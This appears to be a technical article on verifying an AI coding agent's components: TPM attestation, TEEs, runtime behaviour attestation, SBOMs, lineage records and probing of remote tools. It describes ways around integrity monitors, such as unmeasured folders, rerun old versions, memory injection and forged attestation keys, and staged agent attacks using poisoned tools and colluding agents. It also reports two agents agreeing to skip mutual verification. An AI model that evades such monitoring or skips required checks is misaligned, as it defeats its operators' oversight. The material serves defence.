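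When a server fails a check, the company can do more than send an alert. Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* describes automated responses. Withdrawing the server's credentials is useful because it limits the damage even if the intruder ignores commands to shut down. For the coding agent, the company could revoke access to the code repository and the bug tracker.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) measured such a response. Keylime detected a policy violation in the log and quote in under a second, then notified the other servers that the failed server's network key was no longer valid. After about three seconds in total, the failed server could no longer communicate with the others over their encrypted network. At the rate assumed earlier, one tool call every 10 seconds, the coding agent would make at most one call in that time. The measurement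 comes from one test system, so a large network could be slower.

IBM has used a narrower form of attestation in its cloud. Peters and Almasi (2021) report that IBM's hardware had to pass attestation before any customer's work could run on it, and that challenges continued during normal operation. The deployment attested firmware and operating-system components, so it would not reveal an altered skill.

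Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing old quotes and logs so that an auditor can replay past checks or ask "what if" questions. If researchers disclosed a flaw in the code-search server today, the company could search last month's logs to find which machines had run the affected version.

### False alarms and gaps in Keylime

*Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines these methods through a case study of Keylime. According to Sasaki and colleagues' summary, unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail attestation, and five weaknesses let attackers avoid detection by IMA. Generating the policy dynamically reduced these problems.

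The verifier raises false alarms because it flags any program whose hash isn't among its reference values. Suppose the coding agent's server installs a security update. If the new hashes haven't been added, the verifier treats the first updated program to run like an intrusion. If the company has set the verifier to withdraw credentials automatically, the agent stops working. To prevent this, the company has to add the new hashes before the update. It also has to remove the old ones afterwards, or the verifier will accept a return to the vulnerable version.

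Software faults can cause false alarms too. Red Hat fixed a bug in which Keylime's verifier processed new log entries incorrectly when a server opened several measured files in quick succession. The value the verifier computed then differed from the one in the TPM, as it would if somebody had deleted an entry.

Missed attacks are harder to notice. In February 2025, after experimenting with IMA and Keylime, Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reported several gaps to the developers of Linux's integrity features. Two arise because IMA normally records an unchanged file only once between restarts.

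In the first case, the intruder puts a program in a folder that Keylime's policy ignores and runs it. IMA records the program, but the verifier disregards the entry. The intruder then moves the program to a folder that the policy covers, within the same file system, and runs it again. IMA treats it as the same file and adds no entry, so Keylime never compares it with the reference values for its new location.

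The second gap appears when someone runs an old version again. Suppose the coding agent's server ran version 0.9.1 of the code-search program on Monday and switched to the repaired version 0.9.3 on Tuesday. If someone runs 0.9.1 again on Wednesday, IMA may not add a new entry, because Monday's is still in the log. The verifier accepted that entry when 0.9.1 was still approved. A restart closes both gaps by starting a new log, so the company could restart the agent's server on a schedule.

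Wang also encountered the gap with scripts described earlier. Measuring every file a program reads would close it, but Wang expected this to be unbearably slow, which is a reason to limit such a rule to the skill folders.

Measurement policies can exclude some locations. An older sample policy in Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* excludes tmpfs, an in-memory Linux file system that many systems use for temporary files. Under that policy, if an agent downloaded a program to tmpfs and ran it there, the program would leave no entry in the measurement log.

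Even a complete log covers only code that the kernel measured before the code ran. If an attacker uses a flaw in the code-search server to insert instructions into its memory while it is running, the file on disk doesn't change, IMA records nothing new, and every quote still matches. An attacker who takes over the kernel can also stop it from sending measurements of new programs to the TPM. The TPM will still sign fresh quotes, because they reflect only the measurements that software has sent it. Requesting quotes more often doesn't help in either case.

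### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from other software on the same machine. The processor isolates the program's memory, so even an administrator who controls the operating system should not be able to read or change it. The processor can also sign a statement about what is inside the TEE, called a quote. This makes TEEs attractive when an agent runs on rented machines.

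Trusted execution environments come in two main forms. Some, such as Intel SGX, protect a part of one application, called an enclave. Others, including Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. The second form suits agents better because a company can put the agent program, its packages and its tool servers inside the same virtual machine.

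By default, an enclave's attestation covers its code and initial state. Sasaki and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the ordinary application that calls the enclave. An attacker could use a tampered application to send false inputs to a genuine enclave, whose quote would remain valid. Changes inside a TEE after start-up can also go unmeasured. *PDRIMA* finds that on Arm's TrustZone, secure start-up and IMA protect the start of the system and the software outside the TEE but leave the TEE exposed while it runs.

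PRA-TLS, the protocol that Sasaki and colleagues propose, adds the missing application. When the application calls an enclave, a separate program on the same machine hashes the application's code. It then asks the TPM for a quote that contains

SHA-256(nonce || application hash).

The remote verifier can therefore tell that the hash belongs to the current request. The researchers used proof software to confirm that the protocol resists replayed, forged and relayed evidence under their assumptions. They assume that nobody alters the kernel or the hashing program after start-up. In their prototype, creating a certificate for a new connection took 172.6 milliseconds, including 171.1 milliseconds to generate a new key.

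A protected virtual machine needs something like IMA for software that loads after its initial measurement. One option is a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that runs inside the protected area. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* combines one with Keylime. Keylime must recognise the virtual TPM's certificate, but the rest of the protocol stays the same.

TEEs offer less protection against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads memory traffic with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted keys that sign Intel's attestation reports, which would let an attacker forge a valid report for an unprotected machine.

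### Attesting the model, tools and prompt

Measuring programs doesn't directly show some things that matter for an agent, such as which system prompt it has loaded from a configuration service. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose checking these things when one organisation's agent sends a request to another's. Their design also verifies the agent's identity, limits its tool calls and keeps a signed log.

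Before the model runs, the attestation check compares the model's name, the code behind a chosen tool, and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with approved values. Nguyen and Husain tested it in a simulation of eight organisations. They ran each attack up to 75 times, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions, and a panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped it.

| Change to the agent | Attacks stopped without the attestation check | Attacks stopped with it |
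|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned search tool | 81% | 100% |
| An altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The attacks in the middle column failed only because the model refused to cooperate. Every model-substitution attack succeeded without the check, because the substituted model did its job normally and gave no sign of the change.

The scores of 100% are unsurprising, because a comparison will always reject a value that differs from the approved one. The simulation identifies the tool by its module and function name, so a change to the function's code that kept both names could pass. It also checks only the first agent that receives a request. If that agent passes the work to another organisation's agent, the simulation doesn't check the second agent's model, tools or prompt.

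The simulated check runs in the same process as the agent and produces no signed report, so it is also not remote attestation in the usual sense. An intruder who controlled that process could change the approved values or skip the comparison. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this, and they measured neither the host machine nor the container. The test supports only the conclusion that a simple comparison can stop a request before an unapproved model or prompt handles it, provided the information about the agent is accurate.

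The released software package also lets an organisation record an agent's approved model, tools and prompt hash in the agent's identity token. Each request must then include a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which the receiving organisation compares with the token. But the machine that hosts the agent produces this report, so without a TPM or TEE to back it, a compromised host can sign a false one. The published results come from the simulation, not from this package.

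All the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, mostly for verifying signatures. The comparison of the model and tool took 0.2 microseconds, excluding the prompt hash. The checks are fast, but these times don't include the time needed to get a quote from hardware. With all its protections active, the system stopped 80% of attacks, up from 40%, across the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain tested in every configuration. Success on ordinary tasks barely changed, at 92% compared with 91%.

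### Attesting a session's skills

Hardware could make such a report harder to forge. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) suggest a hardware-backed report covering all of an agent's skills and tools at the start of a session. This is part of the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy (MIGT), a framework for managing the identities and permissions of AI agents and other software. They describe the hardware proposal as speculative and have not built it.

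The agent would have to load a fixed set of skills and tools before starting work. The TEE would then include them in its initial measurement. If h_R is the hash of the agent program, h_M the hash of the model and h₁ to hₙ the hashes of the skills and tools, the session's measurement could be

M = H(h_R || h_M || h₁ || … || hₙ).

Another organisation could check M before accepting the agent's request. It would learn that the agent started with the approved set and, if the agent program allows no additions, that it has no other tools. If the coding agent needed a new package or skill mid-task, it would have to start a new session with a new measurement. The method would also need the model's hash, which the operator can't obtain for a hosted model.

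Like any matching hash, a matching measurement doesn't show that a skill is safe. Kurtz and Krawiecka also identify what they call the composition problem, in which components that are harmless separately become dangerous together. The coding agent's code-search tool can read a file that contains a password, and its bug-tracker tool can post a comment that outsiders can see. If the agent uses one after the other, it can publish the password even though each tool does what the company approved.

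A reviewer can't easily examine every combination of components, because n components form 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. The example agent's two skills and two tool servers form 11, which a person could review, but 20 skills and servers form 1,048,555. Kurtz and Krawiecka therefore propose scoring the risk of the whole set for each session, in addition to attesting the individual parts.

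They also distinguish attesting the substrate, meaning the hardware and software an agent runs on, from attesting its behaviour. If a conventional program always follows the same steps, a verifier that knows which program is running can largely predict what it will do. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the same measured components can produce a careful bug fix in one run and leak a password in the next.

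For the same reason, software outside the model should decide whether to require attestation. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were instructed to verify each other's identity. In one run, the agents agreed that only one of them would verify the other.

### Attesting what an agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests an agent's actions instead of its code. AEGIS is for agents on supercomputers, where many users share storage and processors. An attacker might hide instructions in a shared data file, and an agent with valid credentials might follow them even though every component still matched its approved hash.

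AEGIS gives each agent a profile of what it may do, such as which folders it may read, which network addresses it may contact and how much data it may send. A monitor in the kernel records when the agent opens files, transfers data, makes connections or starts programs. Every second, AEGIS signs a record of these actions and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on the severity of a violation, the system can slow the agent, remove its access to files, pause it, or stop it and revoke its credentials.

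Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack on a real server, three times each. In one, a compromised tool gave the agent malicious instructions. In another, two agents cooperated, with one leaving data in a shared folder for the other to send out. AEGIS detected all 12 attacks in its next report. Changing the time between reports had a predictable effect:

| Time between reports | Median time until detection | Processor time used by the verifier |
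|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The detection time is half the interval because the researchers started each attack midway between two reports. The longest delay would be about one full interval. With one-second reports, the attacks sent out a median of between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, which is enough for a password or an access key.

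Monitoring also slows the agent's own work. In tests that only repeated one operation, opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer. Whole tasks should slow down much less. In simulated workloads, the slowdown ranged from 0.33% for tasks that mostly calculate to 3.87% for tasks that mostly read and write files. A coding agent constantly opens files, so its slowdown would probably be closer to 3.87%.

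In a controlled comparison on the same four attacks, AEGIS detected all four. Network filtering, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two, and a system that analysed each agent separately detected none. AEGIS relied on several specialised checks, and removing any one of them caused it to miss one attack. A policy based only on file paths missed all four. The check that caught the compromised tool in this comparison searches for known patterns of malicious instructions and is off by default.

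AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. Even if the actions had been randomly selected from normal work, a true false-alarm rate of about 7% per action would have produced no alarms 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.07)⁴² ≈ 0.05. At 360 tool calls an hour, a 7% rate would mean about 25 false alarms an hour.

AEGIS also needs a kernel and a monitoring program that nobody has tampered with. Its signatures show that the monitoring program sent the record, but that program may receive false information if an intruder controls the kernel. The company could attest the kernel and the monitoring program with a TPM and then use AEGIS to watch the agent, so that each method covers part of what the other misses.

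### When another company owns the machine

The coding agent's operator can install Keylime on its own server and write the policy. The tracker company would have to produce the quotes for the bug tracker, which MCP doesn't require, and provide reference values. A quote might prove that the company's machine is running a program with the hash 6f3d…, but the operator learns little from this unless somebody it trusts has examined that program.

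The quote also has to come from the machine that handles the call. Behind a load balancer, one machine could answer the attestation request and another could run `close_issue`. RA-TLS, the protocol that PRA-TLS extends, avoids this by putting an enclave's quote inside the certificate that sets up the encrypted connection. The quote covers the connection's public key, so the operator knows the enclave it checked is at the other end.

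The tracker company may hesitate to share a full IMA log because it could reveal other customers' software. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by keeping separate measurements for each container, so a customer can check one container and the software it depends on without seeing the rest. The paper reports fast verification regardless of the number of containers.

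Few organisations may be ready to offer attestation. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, reviews 110 publications from 2020 to 2025. It concludes that hardware-based attestation gives stronger assurance than a device's own unsupported report, but that its use remains limited in zero-trust systems, which check every request instead of trusting everything inside a network. Until the tracker company and the model provider supply quotes and meaningful reference values, the coding agent's operator can attest its own server but has to trust what those companies say is running on their servers.

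## Keeping the bill of materials in line with what is running

Attestation gives the company a list of hashes that its server has measured. An SBOM links those hashes to named components and versions, so the company can quickly check whether it is running a release newly reported as dangerous. That check is only as accurate as the SBOM, and an SBOM made when the company built the agent can be out of date the same afternoon.

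### Six bills of materials for one program

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguishes six types of SBOM, which draw on different sources of information. According to CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents*, one document can combine several types. For the coding agent, the six could look like this:

| Type | Where the information comes from | What it could show for the coding agent |
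|---|---|---|
| Design | The plan for the software | A code-search tool server, with no version yet |
| Source | The source files and version list | `code-search-mcp` in any 0.9.x release from 0.9.3, plus packages used only for testing |
| Build | The build process | `code-search-mcp` 0.9.3 with its hash, and the 40 packages |
| Analysed | The finished container image | The same packages and the base image's system files, but perhaps not a program that the scanner can't recognise |
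| Deployed | The software installed on the server | The skills and settings in folders outside the image as well |
| Runtime | The running system | A package that the agent installed during a task, and its connection to the bug tracker |

All six lists could be accurate and still differ. A source SBOM, for example, may contain packages that never run. Only the runtime type's definition mentions connections to outside services, which an agent needs if it uses a remote tool server. However, producing a runtime SBOM requires monitoring the running system, and CISA notes that some details appear only after the software has run long enough to use all its functions.

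The company should record each SBOM's type, for which SPDX has a standard vocabulary. Otherwise, a test package that appears only in the source SBOM could look like a component somebody removed from the server.

### Drift as two set differences

Let D be the set of components that the SBOM declares, and O the set that the company observes on the running agent. Drift then consists of two sets:

- O \ D, the components observed but not declared
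- D \ O, the components declared but not observed

Suppose the company made a build SBOM on October 12 and added the skills, prompt, tool definitions and model name by hand. With exactly 40 packages, D has 47 entries. The company then watches the agent from October 14 to 16 and finds:

| Set | Components | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and observed | The image, 38 packages, the release-notes skill, the bug tracker's tool definitions, the system prompt and the model's name | 43 |
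| Observed but not declared | `code-search-mcp` 0.9.4, a package called `table-reader` that the agent installed, and a third tool server | 3 |
| Declared but not observed | `code-search-mcp` 0.9.3, the `migrate-database` skill and two packages | 4 |

The code-search server appears in both differences because it was specified with a floating version, and a restart brought in the newer release. If the company compared only names, the server would match and the update would go unnoticed. Each entry should therefore combine a name, a version and a hash.

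Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, turn these sets into rates. Written with D and O, and with |X| for the number of entries in X, they are:

- capture rate = |D ∩ O| / |O| = 43/46, or about 93%
- missed components = |O \ D| / |O| = 3/46, or about 7%
- surplus entries = |D \ O| / |D| = 4/47, or about 9%

In their design, a person decides what to do when, for example, more than 2% of the expected components are missing or have the wrong hash. The coding agent has 47 components, so one missing component or wrong hash would exceed that limit.

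The three undeclared components need attention first because nobody has approved them. The unobserved ones are less urgent. The agent loads the database skill only for database tasks and may not have had one in three days, so the company should keep the skill on the list. If the two packages remain unused for months, removing them would leave less code to monitor.

### How far SBOM generators disagree

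These calculations assume that D was complete to begin with. *Mind the Gap: How SBOM Specification Ambiguities Lead to Divergent Software Bills of Materials* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. It compared each SBOM with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the installer chose.

| Generator | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found | JavaScript entries with a hash |
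|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | 0% |

Much of the gap comes from a choice to leave many development dependencies out of the lists that Syft and Trivy produce. These are packages that programmers need to build and test the product but not to run it. The tools omit them inconsistently. In one project that used the npm installer, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages, but in two projects with other installers, it listed both kinds in full.

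A coding agent runs tests as part of its work, so it executes test packages on the company's server. If the company's SBOM generator omits these packages, which may be reasonable for a web server, every later check could pass while a malicious test package ran.

The missing hashes are just as serious for re-checking, because an SBOM from Syft or Trivy, in the configuration tested, would give the company each component's name and version but no hash to compare against. Both tools also produced an empty SBOM when a project had no lockfile. An automated comparison should treat an empty SBOM as a failure, because searching it will never find a vulnerable package.

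Two tools may describe the same package differently. A lockfile can install one package under another's name, and Prado and colleagues found cases where cdxgen and Trivy reported the alias while Syft reported the real name. If the company made D with one tool and O with another, such a package would appear in both differences although nothing had changed. The company should use the same tool, version and settings for both lists, and convert names to one form before comparing them.

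Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, built small test programs in six languages, so they knew what each one contained. They ran five bill-of-materials generators on each of 45 tests. The generators found most packages that a package manager had installed. None of them found a source file that a developer had copied into a project, or the system's C library when a program in another language called it. The generators detected code loaded during execution only in the Java and Go tests.

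Syft and Trivy failed every Python test in which the version list did not give an exact version, because by default they don't infer one. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), a separate evaluation on Python projects, found that the tools it tested were moderately accurate at detecting packages but generally poor at describing them. A wrong version can hide a flaw or cause a false alarm. One tool, gh-sbom, gave the right version 66.6% of the time, and most others did much worse.

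Radanliev and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their scanner reported a flaw in version 2.7.1 of torch, a machine-learning library, when they scanned a project directly, but none when they scanned an SBOM of the same project. The direct scan had included a Python environment that the SBOM scan did not cover. A clean SBOM scan can therefore mean that the SBOM left out the vulnerable package.

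### Watching what the agent loads

To obtain O, the company has to record what the agent uses while it runs. *Bomfather* (Srinivasan, Naveen and Naveen, 2025) describes a tool that does this for files using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel. Whenever a process opens or reads a file, Bomfather records the path, the process and the SHA-256 hash of the contents. It then converts the files into package addresses and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, so two builds with identical files should have the same root hash.

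Srinivasan and colleagues demonstrated Bomfather on one build of the Go compiler. The build instructions named five things to install. Bomfather recorded 185,184 file accesses, including 10,032 Go source files and 26 shared libraries that the build loaded as it ran. The short list of declared dependencies left out much of what the build used, but this doesn't mean that thousands of components were missing, because one package can contain hundreds of files and a process may open the same file many times.

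The demonstration covered software builds, not a running agent, and the paper gives no figures for how much the monitoring slows the machine. Srinivasan and colleagues expect the method to capture the modules that Python and JavaScript programs load, but did not test this.

A coding agent would also produce many misleading records, because when it searches a repository for a function name, it opens thousands of files without running any of them. The company would have to separate files that the agent executes, or loads as instructions, from files that it only reads as data. The distinction isn't always clear, since the agent opens a skill's `SKILL.md` like any other text file.

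File monitoring can't observe components on other machines. For those, the agent program has to log the hash of each tool definition it passes to the model and the model name that the provider returns. It should also log the hash of the system prompt, because the prompt may arrive over the network without being saved to a file.

Radanliev and colleagues combine monitoring with snapshots. Their system makes an SBOM when the container starts, another after it resolves its dependencies and a third just before it writes its output. It compares and merges the three, so a package that the program downloads partway through still appears in the final list. A separate monitor records modules as they load. When the researchers switched it off, the system missed packages that loaded late.

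They call the result an agentic AIBOM because three cooperating modules make decisions during the run. The modules follow fixed policies and don't use a language model. One is called MCP but is unrelated to the Model Context Protocol. The researchers tested the system on conventional data analysis in R and Python, such as anonymising records and fitting a statistical model. It used about 4% of processor time and less than 300 MB of memory. On repeated runs, it rebuilt the software environment correctly every time, and 96.4% of outputs were byte-for-byte identical.

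This system has been tested for programs that do the same thing on every run. A language-model agent's final list could differ between two runs of the same task even if nobody changed anything, so the company would have to compare each list with everything it has approved, not just with the previous run's list.

Some systems block undeclared components as well as recording them. SBOM.exe, a research tool for Java, builds a list of approved classes, the units of code in a Java program, and stops the program from loading any others. Such a list could stop attacks like Log4Shell, in which attackers made a common logging library fetch and run a class from their server. A similar rule would suit the coding agent's tool servers, whose code should change only with a new release, but not the workspace, where the agent writes and runs new code all day.

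### Lineage as a graph of signed records

An inventory shows which components are present, but not where they came from or what they could reach. For that, the company needs the lineage of each component, which it can store as a graph. The nodes are things such as a source commit (one saved state of the source code), a file or a running program. Each edge is a signed record that connects two of them. For version 0.9.4 of the code-search server, part of the graph could look like this, with invented values:

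```
source commit 9be2…
   |   build record, signed by the build service
file 31f8…  (code-search-mcp 0.9.4)
   |   deployment record, signed by the release system
server of agent A
   |   load event, signed by the monitor on that server
process started October 14, 09:02
   |   access record, signed by the identity service
write access to the code repository
```

The public standard in-toto defines a common format for attestations, which are signed statements about software. Each attestation identifies a piece of software by its hash and makes a claim about it. A second public standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), defines what a claim about a build should contain and how well the build service must protect it. Level 1 requires a build record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another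 and keep the signing key inaccessible to the build steps.

A simplified SLSA record in the in-toto format could read:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "code-search-mcp-0.9.4", "digest": { "sha256": "31f8…" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": { "workflow": "release.yml" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "source", "digest": { "gitCommit": "9be2…" } }
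      ]
    },
    "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "hosted-builder" } }
  }
}
```

The hashes link the records. If the deployment record also contains 31f8…, the company can trace the file on the server back to commit 9be2…. It can then follow other edges forward from that commit, for instance to a second package that the same intruder may have altered.

The chain can break in several places. The publisher of the database skill may never have issued a build record, because a skill is a folder of files that nobody has to build. A package's hash may stop matching when the installer unpacks it, because the build record covers the archive while the load event covers one file from inside it. To connect them, the company needs a list of each package's files and their hashes. A package that the agent installs during a task has no deployment record unless the agent's installer creates one.

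These standards usually don't cover the lower part of the graph. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* used in-toto attestations that met SLSA Level 3 in its experiments, but notes that such methods mainly secure a component's origin and don't connect it with evidence from the running system. The company has to produce load events itself, ideally supported by signed measurements from the server's hardware. For the remote bug tracker, the graph ends at the tool definition unless the tracker company supplies its own records.

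### Tracing a malicious version

Suppose a researcher reports on October 20 that `code-search-mcp` 0.9.4 steals access keys. The company runs three copies of the coding agent and wants to know which of them loaded that version, when, and with what credentials. With the lineage graph, it can proceed as follows:

1. Take the hash of the malicious release, 31f8…, from the report or the package registry.
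2. Find every deployment record and load event that contains it.
3. For each load event, note the time s when the program started and the time t when it stopped.
4. Find each credential whose period of validity, from a to b, overlaps with the run. The two overlap if a ≤ t and s ≤ b.

The search could return this:

| Agent | When it ran version 0.9.4 | Credentials valid in that period |
|---|---|---|
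| A | October 14, 09:02, to October 16, 18:30 | Code repository (write) and bug tracker |
| B | Never, although the file is on its disk | None |
| C | October 15, 11:20, until now | Code repository (write), bug tracker and cloud test account |

Agent B downloaded the update but has not restarted its tool server, so the old version is still in memory. The company should delete the new file before the next restart. Agent A also had a credential for the cloud test account, but it expired on October 13, before the malicious version started. The company has to stop the program on agent C and replace the credentials of A and C. It should also review the code changes that these two agents proposed, since the malicious program could have altered them.

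A search of the build SBOM from October 12 would have returned no agents, because that SBOM lists version 0.9.3. An inventory of the files installed on each server on October 20 would have listed B and C, but could have missed A if somebody had since replaced the file there. Only the load events give the right answer for all three.

The company must keep these records long enough for a warning to arrive, which took nine days for postmark-mcp and more than three years for the OpenSSH flaw. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. If an agent starts 20 sessions a day and writes 200 bytes for each of its 47 components in each session, a year of load events takes about 69 MB.

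### Matching new notices to an unchanged inventory

According to Radanliev and colleagues, more than 30,000 new vulnerabilities are published each year, or over 80 a day, so the company has to keep checking its inventory even when nothing in it has changed. An automated search can compare each new notice with the package addresses in the SBOM, which takes far less work than scanning every server again. If a notice covers `http-helper` from version 2.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.4.2, it matches the agent's version 2.4.1.

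Skills and prompts are harder to match because they usually have no package address. The company can record each skill's repository and hash and compare them with lists of known malicious files, but it may also have to read security news.

Both of Radanliev's papers repeat an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components can't be exploited in that product. For example, a program may include a vulnerable library without ever calling the faulty function. A supplier or other party can record this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, which states whether a product is affected by a given vulnerability, not affected, already fixed or still under investigation. CISA (2023) released minimum requirements for these documents.

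The company can use VEX statements to shorten its list. If 40 notices match the coding agent's packages and credible statements rule out 38, two remain to investigate. But a supplier that wrongly declares its product unaffected can hide a real flaw, so the company should check who signed each statement.

*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, from largely the same researchers as the agentic AIBOM, describes a way to produce such statements from evidence about the running agent. It treats a vulnerability as exploitable only if three conditions hold:

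exploitable = present and active and feasible

The system classifies an agent as affected by a flaw only if the flawed component is in the SBOM or AIBOM, the agent has used it, and the company's security rules permit the attack. Suppose a flaw in `http-helper` lets a malicious website read files from any machine that connects to it. The agent uses the package to contact the bug tracker, so the first two conditions are met. If the firewall allows connections only to the bug tracker, the agent can't reach the malicious website, and the system classifies the agent as not affected.

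The researchers tested this on about 10,000 component entries. Some came from public container images and exported SBOMs, and others were synthetic entries from simulated AI systems with 50 to 5,000 components.

| Measure | Matching by SBOM alone | With evidence from the running system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that were correct | 71% | 96% |
| Share of exploitable flaws found | 88% | 92% |

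At these rates, the SBOM alone would produce 88 correct and about 36 false warnings for every 100 exploitable flaws, while the full system would produce 92 correct and about 4 false ones. That would cut false warnings by almost 90%, but the paper reports a reduction of 37% to 42% and doesn't explain the difference. It also states that its tests rely on features derived from its own framework, so the results don't replace an independent benchmark.

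Monitoring increased processing time by 6% to 9%, and the largest simulated system took about 14 minutes to assess. Components specific to AI, such as models, prompts and tool connectors, made up 22% of the total. Including them in the inventory and monitoring their use changed the verdict in 31% of the cases that involved them.

The second condition, use, is unreliable for an agent because its next task may need a package it has never used. A verdict of "not affected" is safer when it depends on a rule that software enforces, such as a firewall setting. The company should store that rule with the verdict and reassess the verdict whenever the rule changes. Neither system has been shown to block an agent automatically based on a VEX statement, and Radanliev and colleagues leave that step to future work.

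### Recording what the agent may do

An agent can become more dangerous without any change to its components. If an administrator gives the coding agent's bug-tracker account permission to delete issues as well as close them, every package, prompt and tool definition still matches its approved hash, and the SBOM remains accurate.

*AgentRiskBOM*, introduced earlier as a separate record of permissions, is meant to capture such changes. It lists the agent's tools, the scope of its credentials, what it remembers, which actions need a person's approval and how far it may act alone. For the bug tracker, an entry could change like this:

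| Field | Approved | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Credential scope | Read, comment, close | Read, comment, close, delete |
| Approval needed before closing an issue | Yes | No |
| Log of tool calls | On | On |

The researchers filled in the schema for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agents Aider and OpenHands. They then made 33 changes to these records, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or switching off logging. Their comparison program found all 33 and classified each correctly, as a comparison of two structured documents should. This shows that the schema can represent such changes, but not that the program would detect one on a live system if nobody had updated the record.

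The company could check the record by applying the same set differences to permissions. If P is the set of permissions in the record and Q is the set that the identity service reports for the agent's credentials, then Q \ P contains the undeclared permissions. In the example, these include the permission to delete issues.

The study also rated each agent's risk and how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from its logs. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Coding agents averaged only 34.6 out of 100 for how well their logs supported reconstruction. The risk ratings are less dependable, because two scoring methods gave agents the same risk label in only 46% of cases, although they ranked the agents in a similar order (correlation of 0.73).

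### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, and manufacturers must update the documentation where appropriate while they support the product. Prado and colleagues give December 2027 as the deadline for full compliance.

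This duty applies to the manufacturer's description of a product and does not require a customer to keep a live inventory of its own servers. The company that runs the coding agent for its own developers would mainly benefit from better SBOMs from its suppliers. If it sold the agent, it would have to supply an SBOM itself.

The United States has more detailed guidance. On July 29, 2026, CISA and agencies from other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces the 2021 version. The new elements include a hash for each component, the SBOM author's signature, the name and version of the tool that made the SBOM, and the stage at which the tool made it. These would make later checks easier, but the document says it creates no new requirements. It also refers to separate guidance on SBOMs for AI, which CISA and its G7 partners released in May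 2026.

The definition of a component could matter as much as the update rules. Reichmann and colleagues compared several official definitions and found that they conflict. On their reading, code that a program loads while running counts as a component under the German security agency's guidelines but not under the Cyber Resilience Act. An SBOM could then meet the Act's requirements and still omit a package that the coding agent installs during a task.

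## Checking behaviour when the code cannot be inspected

The remote bug tracker and the hosted model can change while the tracker's definition and the model's name stay the same. Unless their owners supply attestation, the coding agent's operator can examine only the responses these services return.

The operator can send the component the same test inputs at approval and again later, then compare the answers. Important changes are hard to tell from ordinary ones, because answers also vary when the weather changes, somebody edits a database or a model picks different words.

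### Recording a tool's answers at approval

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe a check of this kind for MCP tools:

1. At approval, a program generates up to 512 test inputs, called probes, from the tool's input schema. They include extreme values, permitted options, and calls with and without optional fields.
2. The program sends the probes to the trusted tool and stores the answers.
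3. It removes volatile fields such as timestamps and request numbers, sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals.
4. Later, it secretly draws m of the stored probes at random and sends them to the current tool.
5. It gives each new answer a distance from the stored one, between 0 (the same) and 1 (completely different), and averages the m distances.
6. It accepts the tool, refuses it, or abstains if the evidence is unclear.

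For a simple answer, the distance is the share of compared fields that differ. Suppose the tracker's `get_issue` tool returns a title, status, assignee, priority and time of last update, and the program ignores the time. If only the priority has changed, one of the four compared fields differs, so the distance is 0.25. The operator would need a test project whose issues nobody edits, because otherwise routine edits would look like a change in the tool.

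When there is only one server to check, the program accepts it if the average distance is at most

s + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

Here s is the average distance between two sets of answers from the trusted tool itself, which is zero if the tool always answers the same way, and δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ = 0.05, s = 0 and all 512 probes, the threshold is 0.06. If the server changed the priority in every answer, the average distance would be 0.25 and the program would refuse the server. If the server changed the priority in a fifth of the answers, the average distance would be 0.05 and the server would pass.

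A public registry may offer several imitations that copy the genuine tool's description. The program picks the candidate whose answers are closest to the stored ones, but only if they are within a threshold and clearly closer than the next candidate's. Otherwise, it leaves the decision to a person or another check.

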